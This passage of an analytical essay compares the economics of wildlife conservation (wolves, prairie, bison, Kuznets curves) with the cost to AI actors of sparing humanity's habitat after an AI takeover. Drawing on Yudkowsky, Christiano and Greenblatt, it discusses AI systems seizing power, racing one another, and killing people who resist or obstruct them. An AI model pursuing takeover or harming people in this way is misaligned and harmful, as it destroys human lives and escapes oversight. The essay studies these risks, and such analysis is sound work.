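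Large predators have returned as well. In *Recovery of large carnivores in Europe's modern human-dominated landscapes*, Chapron, Kaczensky and colleagues (2014) found that about a third of mainland Europe had at least one of four species: the brown bear, the Eurasian lynx, the grey wolf and the wolverine. Most of their populations were stable or growing. Wolves have continued to spread since then. In *Continuing recovery of wolves in Europe*, Di Bernardi and colleagues (2025) estimated that there were at least 21,500 wolves in 2022, 58% more than a decade earlier.

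Chapron and colleagues attribute the recovery to laws that protect the animals, public support, and practices that help people and carnivores live side by side. Cheap, abandoned farmland probably also gave the returning wolves more room and more food, since forest and scrub shelter the deer and wild boar they eat. But wolves could use this land only because people had stopped killing them. Europe also had plenty of poor mountain land when people were wiping out its wolves. People had no need of that land, but they shot and poisoned wolves there too, to protect their sheep.

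The wolves have also spread beyond cheap land and now breed in the Netherlands, one of the most crowded countries in Europe. The burden of conservation there has little to do with land prices and comes mostly from dead livestock, fencing and parents' worry. This burden is small for Europe as a whole but large for some shepherds, and the EU has recently lowered the wolf's legal protection.

### Where people wanted the land

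The tallgrass prairie of North America shows what can happen to nature on good soil. It once covered about 170 million acres, and less than 4% is left. Most of what remains is in the Flint Hills of Kansas and Oklahoma, where the rock is so close to the surface that settlers could not plough and grazed cattle instead. Illinois State University reports that a visit to Brazil reminded Runte of his thesis and of his own government's failure to save the prairies.

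Timing may explain part of this loss. Settlers had ploughed much of the prairie before the United States had a conservation movement, and few people would have thought of grass as scenery. But if price had been no obstacle, later governments could have bought farms and resown prairie grasses on a large scale, and they have done this only in small patches. When Congress created a national preserve for tallgrass prairie in 1996, it chose the Flint Hills.

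Some valuable land has been protected too. New York has kept Central Park, though developers would pay an enormous sum for it. Joppa and Pfaff mention that US wildlife refuges, unlike the country's other protected areas, tend to be on low-lying, productive land, because the government chose many of them for breeding birds. A mountain park would not help birds that nest in lowland marshes, so governments do sometimes pay more for land when cheap land would not serve the purpose.

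Protection can also end when somebody finds a use for the land, as it did at Yosemite. In *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019) collected every case they could find of governments removing or weakening protection between 1892 and 2018. Governments in 73 countries had removed about 520,000 square kilometres from protection and relaxed the rules on another 1.66 million. Of these decisions, 62% involved large-scale industry, such as mining, oil or dams. More than three-quarters had come since 2000, although by then there were also many more parks to cut.

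The area that has lost all protection equals only about 1% of the area protected today, counting both land and sea. But most governments have never had much reason to remove protection, because most of their parks are on land that industry doesn't want. The fairest test of their commitment would be to count only the parks where someone has found oil or gold, or wants to build a dam, and see how many kept their protection. Nobody seems to have done this worldwide.

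### How much of the success was cheap

The low cost of the land seems to explain why most of the forest inside parks survives. In Colombia, parks kept 98.5% of their forest over 15 years and similar unprotected land kept 97.4%, so almost all the forest still standing in the parks would have survived without protection. In Costa Rica, over a much longer period, about nine-tenths of the protected forest would also have survived without it.

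The share of forest saved by protection grows with time. If Colombia's losses continued at the same rates for a century, the unprotected land would lose about 16% of its forest and the parks about 10%. New roads and higher crop prices could widen the gap by making remote land worth clearing. A park that achieves nothing in its first fifty years may be very useful later, if the government still enforces the rules once clearing becomes profitable.

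Low cost makes a place easier to protect, but somebody still has to want to protect it. Cheapness doesn't explain why Southeast Asian parks hold out against loggers, or why Congress came to refuse dams that it would once have allowed. Nearly every country has cheap land, but according to *The socioeconomic and environmental niche of protected areas*, the strictest protected areas cluster where human development is high and there are many non-governmental organisations.

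Cheap land was also not enough to save every animal that lived on it. The Arabian oryx lived in deserts that no farmer wanted, but hunters valued the animal itself.

The emperor penguin is now Endangered because of climate change, even though Antarctica is about as cheap as land can be. Nobody farms there, and a treaty forbids mining, but the warming comes mostly from power stations, cars and farms thousands of miles away. To spare the penguin's habitat, people would have to give up burning coal and oil or pay for something cleaner, and the price of land in Antarctica doesn't affect that cost. The human habitat would be in a similar position during an industrial expansion, so the relevant opportunity cost is the value of the industry that AI actors would have to limit, clean up or move elsewhere.

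## What it would cost AI systems to spare the human habitat

Some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible say that superintelligent AI would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky answered them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He agrees that the Earth needs only a tiny share of the solar system's resources, but he doesn't think this would save it.

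### The Earth's share of the sunlight

Yudkowsky imagines a Dyson swarm that catches all of the Sun's light except what passes through a gap towards the Earth. Sunlight spreads evenly in every direction, so at the Earth's orbit it covers a sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometres. The Earth blocks a disc with a radius of about 6,400 kilometres, and the disc's area is about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sphere's. Yudkowsky compares asking for this share of the light to asking Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury-goods company LVMH, for $77 of his $170 billion.

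The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a gap in the collectors that always stays between the Sun and the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why such a gap would be hard to make in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on their book's website. Collectors closer to the Sun have to orbit faster than the Earth, so a gap between them would not follow the Earth by itself.

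*Welfare biology and AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two ways round this. The collectors could carry small engines and move aside whenever they would block the Earth's light, or the builders could leave out every collector that might ever block it. Over a year, the line from the Sun to the Earth sweeps out a thin ring, and keeping that ring empty would reduce the swarm's output by about 4 parts in 100,000. That is nearly 100,000 times the loss from the single hole, or about $7 million in Arnault's case.

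Leaving the ring empty would lose more sunlight than this, because the calculation treats the Sun as a point, when it is 109 times as wide as the Earth. A collector at Mercury's distance would block some of the Earth's light if it came within about 430,000 kilometres of the line between the centres of the Sun and the Earth. The empty ring would therefore have to be about 170 times as wide, and would lose about 0.7% of the Sun's output.

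An empty ring would also rule out every ordinary orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth is. Each of these orbits lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so it crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice on each lap, however it is tilted.

Very light collectors could avoid this problem. Sunlight pushes on whatever it hits, and based on the figures in McInnes (2026), *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, a perfect mirror weighing about 1.5 grams per square metre could float above the Sun without orbiting. Office paper weighs about fifty times as much. McInnes also mentions orbits stacked in parallel planes, which would not have to cross the Earth's orbit.

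Turning the collectors is simpler than tilting their orbits. Each one could turn edge-on to the Sun while passing between the Sun and the Earth. At Mercury's distance, a collector orbiting in the same plane as the Earth would have to do this for about six and a half hours every 116 days, and most collectors on tilted orbits would do it less often. On average the swarm would let through about 1.4 parts in 100,000 of the Sun's light. Nearly all of that light would miss the Earth, so collectors further out could still catch it. Yudkowsky's figure is therefore about right as a minimum, provided somebody controls every collector.

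Heat would be a bigger problem than shade. The collectors and the machines they power would turn nearly all the energy they caught into heat and give it off as infrared radiation. If the radiation spread out evenly, the Earth would receive about as much energy from the swarm as it now gets from the Sun, on top of the sunlight through the gap. By a rough calculation, that would warm the planet by about 50 degrees Celsius.

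Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar panels around the Sun only if the sphere were larger than the Earth's orbit and the Earth's temperature could be controlled. Thompson, in *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, reports that large spheres would warm the Earth by 140 degrees. Peters calculated that a partial sphere more than twice as far from the Sun as the Earth could turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees.

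A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay suggested aiming the infrared away from the Earth or putting a shield in front of the planet. A shield with ten times the area of the Earth's disc would be about 3 parts in 100 million of the area of a full swarm at Mercury's distance. That fraction is dozens of times the Earth's share of the sunlight, but still a tiny part of the project.

### Why delay may cost more

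A Dyson swarm would come late in an industrial expansion, and the human habitat could be gone long before anyone built one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who has argued with Soares about this, thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth are a much more important danger than the swarm. AI actors could avoid the damage by limiting their heat and pollution, staying off farmland, and moving industry into space. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would delay them by "more like a month than a year".

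Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes a similar view in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which considers AI systems that have already taken nearly all power from humans. He thinks their main loss from keeping humans alive through an industrial expansion would be from delay, which would probably last less than a month and very likely less than a year. That delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

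Neither shows how he arrived at a month, but the billionth is easier to check. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Something that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume within reach therefore shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, or one part in 60 billion a month. An actor that never left the solar system would lose a similar share by waiting a year, because the Sun has about five billion years left.

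An actor that only ever used the Sun would lose as much energy from leaving a permanent gap for the Earth as from a delay of just over two years. The delay would lose more energy than the gap only for actors that expect to spread to many other stars, because it reduces the energy they get from every star and the gap reduces only what they get from the Sun.

### Uploads, shelters or the whole Earth

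Greenblatt points out that AI actors could keep humans alive without keeping the Earth fit for them. Of the options he considers, scanning people's brains and running them as software would take the fewest resources, which he thinks might be a trillionth of long-run resources or less. Keeping people's bodies alive in shelters while industry boils the oceans outside would take more. Preserving the Earth would take the most, though probably still less than a billionth.

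By a rough estimate, keeping everyone alive would take far less energy than the Earth receives from the sun. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. Growing their food under lamps might take a hundred times as much energy as the food contains, or 80 terawatts in all, which is about four times humanity's total energy use today. The Earth receives about 2,000 times those 80 terawatts in sunlight.

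An actor that cares only slightly about humans has a reason to choose the option that satisfies that concern with the fewest resources, and only the option that takes the most resources spares the human habitat. Greenblatt counts uploading as death for anyone who would not accept it on reflection. Shelters would be more like the captive breeding that saved the Arabian oryx, although the oryx still had desert habitat to return to.

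### Cheap only for those who want it

Yudkowsky's main point is that an actor won't make even a small sacrifice for something it doesn't want. Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive biscuit, but in Yudkowsky's words, "if he wanted to" is "doing almost all of the work". An AI that doesn't care about anything living on Earth would close the gap because doing so would leave it slightly better off.

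Another LessWrong commenter objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77 in the example. Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with this. He says Arnault could not pay for everything that costs $77, because his money would run out before he had paid for three billion such things, so being rich doesn't make him likely to pay for any particular one. A third commenter replied that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is a more modest request. This could sway an actor that respects property or promises, but it gives an indifferent one no reason to agree.

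Humans also couldn't easily buy the sunlight with their work. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky accepts this, but points out that it doesn't guarantee that the less productive side will earn enough to live on. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay. Similarly, an AI actor might get more out of the Earth's sunlight by using it directly than by leaving it to humans and buying what they make.

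People would have more to sell early in an industrial expansion, while they still owned the land and the mines. But selling these to AI actors could destroy the habitat, because a landowner may get a good price for a site whose industrial use heats the air for everyone else.

Christiano agrees that an AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people, and that this could happen simply because it didn't care about them. But he thinks total indifference is less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Because sparing humans would take so few resources, even a very weak preference could decide whether an AI does it. Christiano says a slight wish to be rid of humans could also outweigh whatever an actor stood to gain or lose in resources.

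Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mostly about whether AI systems would care at all, and much less about how much those systems would give up by sparing the human habitat. That amount still matters, because it determines how much AI systems would have to care to spare the habitat.

### The cost to one actor in a race

The estimates of a billionth or less are for all AI actors together. A single actor that slowed down while its rivals kept building could lose far more.

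Suppose two AI actors are the same size and both double every year. One of them stops building for a month to protect the human habitat. From then on, it is as large as its rival was a month earlier, which makes it 5.6% smaller (2 to the power of −1/12 is about 0.944). If both double every month instead, the same month's pause leaves it half the size of its rival.

| Time both actors take to double | Size of the one that waits a month, compared with its rival | Its share of the two together |
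|---|---|---|
| One year | 94% | 49% |
| Three months | 79% | 44% |
| One month | 50% | 33% |
| One week | 5% | 5% |

The economy as a whole loses almost nothing in any of these cases. Growth has to stop once the actors are using all the energy and material within reach, and a month's delay postpones that point by at most a month. But if only one actor waits, its rival may claim most of those resources first, whereas neither would fall behind if both waited.

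How much an AI actor gives up in a month's delay also depends on how fast it is growing. If sparing the habitat delays AI actors by one doubling, the delay is a month when they double monthly and a year when they double yearly. In either case, if only one actor spares the habitat, it ends up half the size of its rival. So a short delay is not very reassuring if it is short only because everything is growing so fast.

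A lasting handicap would be worse than a single pause. An actor that always runs cleaner but more expensive factories might take thirteen months to double in size while its rival takes twelve. After ten years it would be about 41% smaller than its rival, and it would keep falling behind.

Restraint by a single AI actor might also achieve very little. If a fisherman stops fishing a reef but his neighbours continue, he gives up his catch and saves few fish. Similarly, an AI actor that limited its own heat would not stop its rivals from warming the planet, so even one that cared quite strongly about humans might see no point in holding back.

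Christiano thinks that conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely cause of human deaths after an AI takeover, because a few days' lead could give one system a much larger share of everything. Greenblatt says that a small motive to keep humans alive might not be enough in a massive industrial race. If the competitors could make and keep agreements to slow down together, sparing humans would not put any of them behind.

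### Expensive at first, cheap later

At the start of an industrial expansion, almost everything AI actors could use is on Earth, where humans live. Yudkowsky and Soares mention oceans that could cool computers until the water boiled away, and rock and metal that could become spacecraft. By leaving these alone, AI actors would give up little compared with what they might own in a million years, but a lot compared with what they owned at the time.

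*Welfare biology and AI* estimates that 1,700 terawatts of extra heat would warm the Earth by about 0.7 degrees. That is about 85 times the power people use today, and an industry that started at today's level and doubled every year would reach it in six to seven years. After that, AI actors would have to stop expanding on the Earth, find a way to remove the heat, or let the temperature keep rising.

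An industry held at that level could still send more than two million tonnes a day out of the Earth's gravity if it spent 1% of its power on launches, even if only a tenth of that energy went into moving the cargo. The limit might not hold AI actors back for long if they could build factories on the Moon or Mercury from local materials. This makes a delay of a month or a year more plausible, though this estimate doesn't include the time needed to build those factories.

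Later, AI systems would gain little from the Earth's energy. *Welfare biology and AI* calculates that all the deuterium in the oceans, a standard fuel for nuclear fusion, would release only as much energy as the Sun gives off in about half a day. The post also describes a plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, in 31 years. The Earth would lose almost no sunlight during the first 27 years and most of its sunlight in the last two or three. By then nearly all industry would be in space.

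The Earth's rock and metal might stay valuable for longer. The Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets and about 0.2% of the mass of all the planets. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only about half of Mercury, so builders could do without the Earth for a long time. But if an actor eventually wanted every planet, sparing the Earth would mean giving up a much larger share of the planets' material than of the sun's light.

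Forests and wolves could return to Europe's abandoned farmland only because some had survived elsewhere. If AI actors ruined the human habitat while sparing it still meant giving up a lot, humans would have nowhere to return from when sparing it later meant giving up little.

### Impatient AI actors

An actor that strongly prefers to have things soon would care more about a month's delay. Greenblatt makes an exception to his estimate for such AI systems, which would lose much more than a millionth of what they value from the delay.

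Even a very patient actor could lose a millionth of a reward's value from a month's delay. It would lose that much if it considered the reward half as valuable when it came 58,000 years later. People are far more impatient. Someone who values a benefit 5% less for each year of waiting loses about 0.4% of its value in a month, millions of times more than Greenblatt's billionth. If AI actors were similarly impatient, the loss from sparing the human habitat would still be small, but a barely noticeable preference for sparing it would no longer be enough.

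Impatience could also help humans. Greenblatt points out that impatient AI systems would have less reason to take over, especially if doing so would take a long time, and might prefer to accept a deal from humans. But companies and governments may well reward the AI systems that deliver results soonest, and even a patient system may still have to hurry if its owner is impatient.

### The cost of looking after humans

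Sparing the human habitat would also take continuing work. Collectors in a Dyson swarm would break down and drift, and *Welfare biology and AI* warns that even a swarm built to spare the Earth would gradually start to block its light without maintenance. AI actors would also have to keep checking new projects for harm to humans as long as any humans were left. This burden would be heaviest, relative to their wealth, in the early years.

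Sparing the human habitat would soon take a trivial amount of energy, but it might still take a significant amount of attention. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when these take few resources. Most people would probably prefer a particular freshwater snail to survive, but few will ever do anything about it. AI actors could similarly have a slight wish to keep humans alive and never act on it. Greenblatt thinks this is plausible but unlikely, partly because AI systems running a huge industry might be better than people at handling small tasks.

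### Whether human resistance changes the price

Humans would resist if their air were becoming unbreathable. A LessWrong commenter argued that this resistance would make killing them not worthwhile. Even weak resistance would be enough if an AI actor lost more from it than it could gain from killing humans, and that gain is very small. The United States could easily conquer Costa Rica, but it has no reason to, because it would lose more than it gained. Attacking humans might also make other AI actors afraid to deal with the attacker.

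Others replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone so suddenly that no one could resist. The AI would then avoid losses from fighting, though perhaps not damage to its reputation.

The argument from resistance is weaker for an industrial expansion than for a deliberate attack, because each new power station does only a little harm. People would have to resist profitable construction that many of their own companies and governments might support. They would have the best chance early on, while they still controlled the land and the power supply, but that is also when AI actors would lose the most by holding back.

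Human resistance can also increase the resources AI systems need to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks that AI systems without complete control might kill large numbers of people to secure their power, and that a very small motive to spare humans would be unlikely to prevent this. Christiano agrees that weaker AI systems could do this, but he thinks a very powerful one could keep humans from becoming a serious nuisance with much less than a trillionth of its resources.

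If people sabotaged power stations to save the climate, AI actors could have a reason to get rid of those people, even if the land they lived on was worth almost nothing. Wolves in Europe's mountains gave humans a similar reason by killing sheep.

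## Rising wealth, and whether it comes in time

Congress let San Francisco flood a valley in Yosemite in 1913, but it refused dams in the Grand Canyon in 1968. Americans were nearly three times as rich per person by then, so perhaps they could afford to leave a canyon alone. If wealth usually has this effect, humans could hope for something similar from AI actors, which would grow rich far faster during an industrial expansion than any country ever has. But AI actors would also do damage faster, and they couldn't reverse all of it once they were rich.

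### The Kuznets curve and the forest transition

In the hopeful pattern that economists call the environmental Kuznets curve, environmental damage rises as a poor country industrialises, levels off at some middle income, and falls as the country becomes rich. It is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that inequality follows a similar course. London's air, for example, grew dirtier through most of the nineteenth century as people burned more coal. It is much cleaner now, and the city is far richer.

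Wealth could reduce damage to wildlife in several ways. People may care more about wild animals once they have enough to eat, their governments can pay for inspectors and park guards, and work moves from farms and factories into offices. But a rich country can also reduce damage at home by importing timber and beef, which only moves the damage elsewhere.

The forest transition is a similar idea about trees. A country clears its forest as its population and farms grow, until the clearing stops and the forest starts to spread again. This happened in much of Europe, largely because farmers left poor land for better-paid work. In other places, wood became so scarce that planting trees became profitable.

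A habitat can keep shrinking even as the damage slows. If a country clears 100,000 hectares of forest one year, 50,000 the next and 10,000 the year after, the forest still gets smaller every year. Even when the forest area grows again, the new trees may be a pine plantation where few of the original species can live.

### Tests on forests and species

National borders offer one of the best tests of how income affects forests, because the land on either side is often similar but incomes differ. *Economic Development and Forest Cover* (Crespo Cuaresma, Danylo and colleagues, 2017) used satellite data to compare forest cover within 50 kilometres of the border in 189 pairs of neighbouring countries, matching land by altitude, slope and soil.

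Richer countries had less forest than their neighbours, up to an income of about $5,500 per person, roughly that of Guatemala in 2005. An income gap as large as that between Guatemala and the Democratic Republic of Congo, the poorest country in the sample, was associated with about 25% less forest in the richer country. The richest countries seemed to have about 10% more forest than those near the turning point, but the evidence for this was weak. In another version of the analysis, the harmful effect of income disappeared above about $9,200 and did not reverse. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues therefore say they have found "at least half" of a Kuznets curve. Income and the other factors they tested explained less than a tenth of the differences in forest between neighbours.

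Other studies of forests have reached different conclusions about whether the curve exists. Choumert, Combes Motel and Dakpo (2013), in *Is the Environmental Kuznets Curve for deforestation a threatened theory?*, collected 547 estimates from 69 studies to find out why. Early studies tended to support the curve, but this changed after 2001, according to *The environmental Kuznets curve for deforestation*, a working-paper version of the same analysis.

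The evidence for species is weaker still. *Biodiversity policy beyond economic growth* (Otero, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) cites two international studies of threatened birds and mammals, and one study of birds in some Canadian habitats, that partly support a Kuznets curve. Several other international studies found no curve, or found that damage fell and then rose as income grew. In the United States, bird diversity fell, recovered and then fell again as the economy grew.

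Otero and colleagues want governments to stop relying on economic growth, so they have a reason to stress the failures. But results they did not discuss are no more consistent. Lawson and Nguyen-Van's *Is there a peaceful cohabitation between human and natural habitats?* (2020) found that the number of threatened species rises and then falls with income, as the theory predicts. Yiew, Lau and colleagues' *The N-shaped environmental Kuznets curve for biodiversity loss* (2025) found a curve that rises, falls and rises again in South and Southeast Asia. *Economic Inequality Predicts Biodiversity Loss* (2007), an analysis of 45 countries, found no curve of any shape, although more unequal countries had lost more biodiversity.

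The number of threatened species is also an unreliable measure of recovery, because a species leaves the threatened list whether it recovers or dies out. A rich country that wiped out its most vulnerable animals long ago may therefore have few threatened species today.

Animal counts avoid this problem. In *The Economic Challenges of Biodiversity Loss in Africa*, Fabre and Vertier (2024) compared vertebrate counts from around the world with local economic output between 1990 and 2015. Where output rose by 1%, there were 0.3–0.5% fewer animals. To check whether growth had caused the decline, they looked at growth that followed the opening of nearby power stations, and again found fewer animals. This check isn't conclusive, since a power station may harm animals directly. Growth seemed to do the most harm in places with middling output and less in places with high output, but this doesn't mean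 that the animals come back as places get richer.

### How fast a country grows

The speed of development may matter more than its level. *Socioeconomic factors predict population changes of large carnivores* (Johnson, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,123 populations of animals such as lions, wolves and bears between 1970 and 2015. The researchers measured development with an index that combines income, education and health. A country's level of development made no clear difference to its carnivores, but rapid development went with steep declines, even after the researchers accounted for habitat loss and climate change. They suspect that people become less tolerant of dangerous animals when their way of life is changing quickly.

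Carnivores could recover once the index was rising by less than about 1.2% a year. Development usually slows as a country gets richer, so carnivore numbers follow something like a Kuznets curve. But Johnson and colleagues warn that if rapid development lasted long enough, the animals could die out locally before it slowed.

They also point out that rich countries had lost some of their large carnivore species before the records began. The species that remained may be better at living near people. So we shouldn't expect carnivores in a poor country that still has all its large carnivore species to do as well as those in rich countries have since 1970.

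An industrial expansion by AI actors could double in size every year. Nobody can convert that rate into points on an index of human development, but it is much faster than any expansion these animals have lived through.

### Damage moved abroad

Rich countries protect their own forests partly by buying products that are made by clearing forests elsewhere. *Global biodiversity loss from outsourced deforestation* (2025) traces the products that 24 developed countries bought between 2001 and 2015 to the forests cleared to produce them. These countries destroyed far more of the ranges of forest animals abroad than at home. Mongabay's *Rich nations fuel global biodiversity loss at disproportionate scale, study finds* (2025) puts the ratio at 15 to 1. The lead author, Alex Wiebe, told Mongabay that the researchers had expected some outsourcing, but not so much compared with the damage at home.

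The ratio is so high partly because many rich countries cleared most of their farmland long ago and now clear little forest at home. The same research attributes 13% of the world's forest habitat loss to rich countries' effects abroad. That is a large share, but most of the loss has other causes, including demand within the countries where the forests are.

Otero and colleagues describe the same problem with raw materials. Some rich countries used less material at home between 1990 and 2008 while their economies grew, but their total use rose when imports were counted. By contrast, Western Europe and North America's damage to wildlife fell between 2000 and 2011, even counting imports. This was largely because people bought less after the financial crisis, and the damage later rose again.

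The worst damage from trade may still be to come. David Wilcove, who studied outsourced deforestation with Wiebe, says in Princeton University's *Trading Extinction?* that extinction rates have fallen in recent decades but could soon rise sharply as tropical countries export more crops and timber.

Humans might want AI actors to move the damage elsewhere. Beef that Europeans import instead of producing may come from a cleared forest in Brazil, where other people and animals live, but a factory that AI actors move to the Moon harms nobody's habitat. However, they would first need enough industry on Earth to build one there, and moving a factory from one part of the Earth to another wouldn't reduce the heat.

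### What conservation money buys

Money does help where people spend it on conservation. In *Reductions in global biodiversity loss predicted from conservation spending* (2017), Waldron, Gittleman and colleagues estimated that $14.4 billion of conservation investment reduced biodiversity loss in 109 countries by an average of 29% per country between 1996 and 2008. They also modelled the effects of growth in the economy, farming and population, and found that the same spending achieves less as these pressures increase, so a country may have to keep raising its budget to get the same result.

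The spending also achieved more in poorer countries and in countries with more threatened species, according to the University of Georgia's *Conservation funding works*. So rich people could do a lot of good by paying for conservation elsewhere, but they pay for little of it. *Relative efforts of countries to conserve world's megafauna* (Lindsey, Chapron and colleagues, 2017) reports that industrialised countries promised in 1992 to give $2 billion a year in conservation aid but were giving only about $1.1 billion.

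Lindsey and colleagues also ranked 152 countries by how much they do to conserve large land animals. They multiplied measures of how much of a country these animals inhabit, how much of that area is strictly protected, and what share of its economic output the country spends on conservation. Botswana came first, followed by Namibia, Tanzania, Bhutan and Zimbabwe. Countries with above-average scores had an average income of about $15,600 per person, compared with $24,100 for the others.

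The ranking shows that a country doesn't have to be rich to keep dangerous animals on a large part of its land. It doesn't show that poverty helps elephants. Botswana scores well partly because it still has elephants, while countries that lost their large animals long ago start at a disadvantage, although they can raise their scores by spending more on conservation at home or abroad. The ranking also doesn't measure whether animal numbers are increasing, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that some countries with good scores are losing their large animals fast.

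The richest countries did better when judged only on funding, spending a larger share of their output on conservation. But that share was still tiny, averaging about 0.02% in Europe and less than 0.01% in Africa. Some of the money had little to do with saving animals. Norway's figure, for example, probably includes the cost of keeping its wolves and other predators scarce.

### How willingness to pay grows with income

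Willingness to pay is the most that a person or society would give up to get or keep something. Its income elasticity is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, people who become twice as rich are willing to pay twice as much for a forest. If it is between 0 and 1, they are willing to pay more than before, but a smaller share of their income.

The newest large estimate of the income elasticity is about 0.6. *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2025) combined 396 studies that had asked people how much they would pay for things such as cleaner air or a protected forest. It compared the average answer with the average income in 735 samples and put the elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7. Across types of benefit, the elasticity ranged from about 0.4 for water purification to 0.9 for nature with spiritual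 or religious value.

In the preprint of the same work, Drupp and colleagues (2023) give 0.77 for biodiversity. They also found 1.91 for the richest quarter of the samples, which would mean that very rich people's concern for nature rises much faster than their income. But this figure is very uncertain, plausibly anywhere from about 0.9 to 3, and the estimate for the richer half of the samples was only 0.71. The largest earlier analysis, by Jacobsen and Hanley (2009), found 0.38 for biodiversity from 46 studies.

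All these estimates come from surveys, and people don't have to pay what they say they would. The surveys also compare different people at different incomes, and none has followed a population while it became a thousand times richer. Actual government spending suggests a higher elasticity, since the richest countries devote a larger share of their output to conservation. But that may also be because rich governments can collect more tax and have to pay their rangers more.

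If the elasticity stays the same at every income, willingness to pay follows a simple formula:

W = k × Y^e

Here W is willingness to pay, Y is income, e is the elasticity, and k is a constant that reflects how much the person cares. With an elasticity of 0.6, a thousandfold rise in income multiplies willingness to pay by 1,000^0.6, which is about 63. Willingness to pay as a share of income therefore falls to 63/1,000, or about 6%, of its original level.

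| Income elasticity | Willingness to pay after income rises 1,000-fold | Share of income, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 14 times as high | 1.4% |
| 0.6 | 63 times as high | 6.3% |
| 0.77 | 204 times as high | 20% |
| 1 | 1,000 times as high | 100% |

In the samples Drupp and colleagues used, the average income was about $38,000 a year and the average willingness to pay was $164. Someone with $38 million a year would pay about $10,300 if the elasticity were 0.6, but $88 million, more than twice their income, if it were 1.91. So an elasticity that high can't last through a thousandfold rise in income, even if it holds for people who are moderately rich today.

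### When wealth isn't enough

Rising wealth helps nature only if people's willingness to pay for it grows faster than the opportunity cost of preserving it. A person who would pay 63 times as much as before to keep a forest may still cut it down if the land has become a thousand times as valuable for other uses.

Suppose a society would pay $10 million a year to keep a valley wild and could earn $1 million a year by farming it, so it has a good reason to protect the valley. Then its income and what it could earn from the valley both grow a thousandfold. If its willingness to pay has an income elasticity of 0.6, it would now pay $630 million a year to keep the valley wild, but it could earn $1 billion a year by using it. The valley would be safe only if the society had originally been willing to pay at least 16 times what it could earn by farming it.

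In Europe, mountain farmland became less valuable while incomes rose, so wealth and cheap land both helped the wolves. On good farmland or above an oilfield, the opportunity cost of leaving land to wildlife may rise at least as fast as income.

The amount AI actors would give up by sparing the human habitat would probably rise and then fall. They would give up nothing by accepting the 1,700-terawatt limit discussed earlier while they used much less power than that, and hardly anything once most of their industry was in space. But in between, when they could build an industry on Earth a thousand times the size of today's, the limit would rule out more than nine-tenths of it. They would therefore give up the most before they had most of their eventual wealth.

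Scarcity may help a little. In the formula Drupp and colleagues use, the value of nature relative to other goods rises as incomes grow and as nature shrinks. Between 1993 and 2016, world income per person grew by 1.82% a year, while their measure of what nature provides fell by 1.01% a year. Multiplying the gap of 2.83 percentage points by 0.59, their estimate of the elasticity, gives a rise of about 1.7% a year in nature's relative value. Even with scarcity included, this is slightly slower than income growth.

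They also describe a version for things people can't live without. As nature shrinks towards the minimum people need, the value of what remains rises steeply. People would probably pay almost anything for the last breathable air. But AI actors don't breathe, so they would value that air more as it ran out only if they cared about the people who need it.

### Lost before the money came

There were billions of passenger pigeons in eastern North America in 1857, when a committee of the Ohio Senate decided that the species needed no protection. But the railways were spreading, and hunters could soon reach any large colony and send the dead birds to the cities by the trainload. The last very large nesting was in Michigan in 1878. By 1900, when Congress passed the first national law against trade in illegally killed wildlife, hardly any were left in the wild. The last passenger pigeon died in Cincinnati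 Zoo in 1914.

The average American is now about six times as rich as in 1914. Many Americans would surely pay to have the passenger pigeon back, and the non-profit Revive & Restore has been trying since 2012 to make a similar bird by editing the genes of a related pigeon. But that wealth can't bring back the original species, which a few laws and some wardens might have saved in the 1870s.

The American bison nearly disappeared at the same time. Hunters used the same railways to sell the hides, and in 1889 the zoologist William Hornaday estimated that only about a thousand bison were left. But a few ranchers had caught calves and kept small herds, and soldiers guarded the last wild bison in Yellowstone. Conservationists later used animals from these herds to stock new reserves. There are now several hundred thousand bison, although most are livestock on ranches.

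Bison and passenger pigeons lived in the same country in the same decades, so differences in income can't explain why only bison survived. Bison breed well in small herds, while passenger pigeons probably needed large flocks to breed. Some people also kept enough bison alive until more people wanted to save them. Later wealth helped pay for more land and larger herds, but this was possible only because some bison were still alive.

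Humans can also live and have children in small groups, so if AI actors grew generous later, a few survivors could multiply again, as the bison did. But this would not help the people who had already died.

### Whether AI actors would have a surplus

AI actors could be very rich and still spend nothing on humans because they reinvest everything. If industry doubles every year, resources that an AI actor invests today instead of spending on humans could grow about a thousandfold in ten years. An actor that cared about humans might therefore prefer to invest first and help later. Some philanthropists reason this way about their investments, and it makes sense for a cause that can wait. But people need food and air in the meantime, so they could die before the help arrived.

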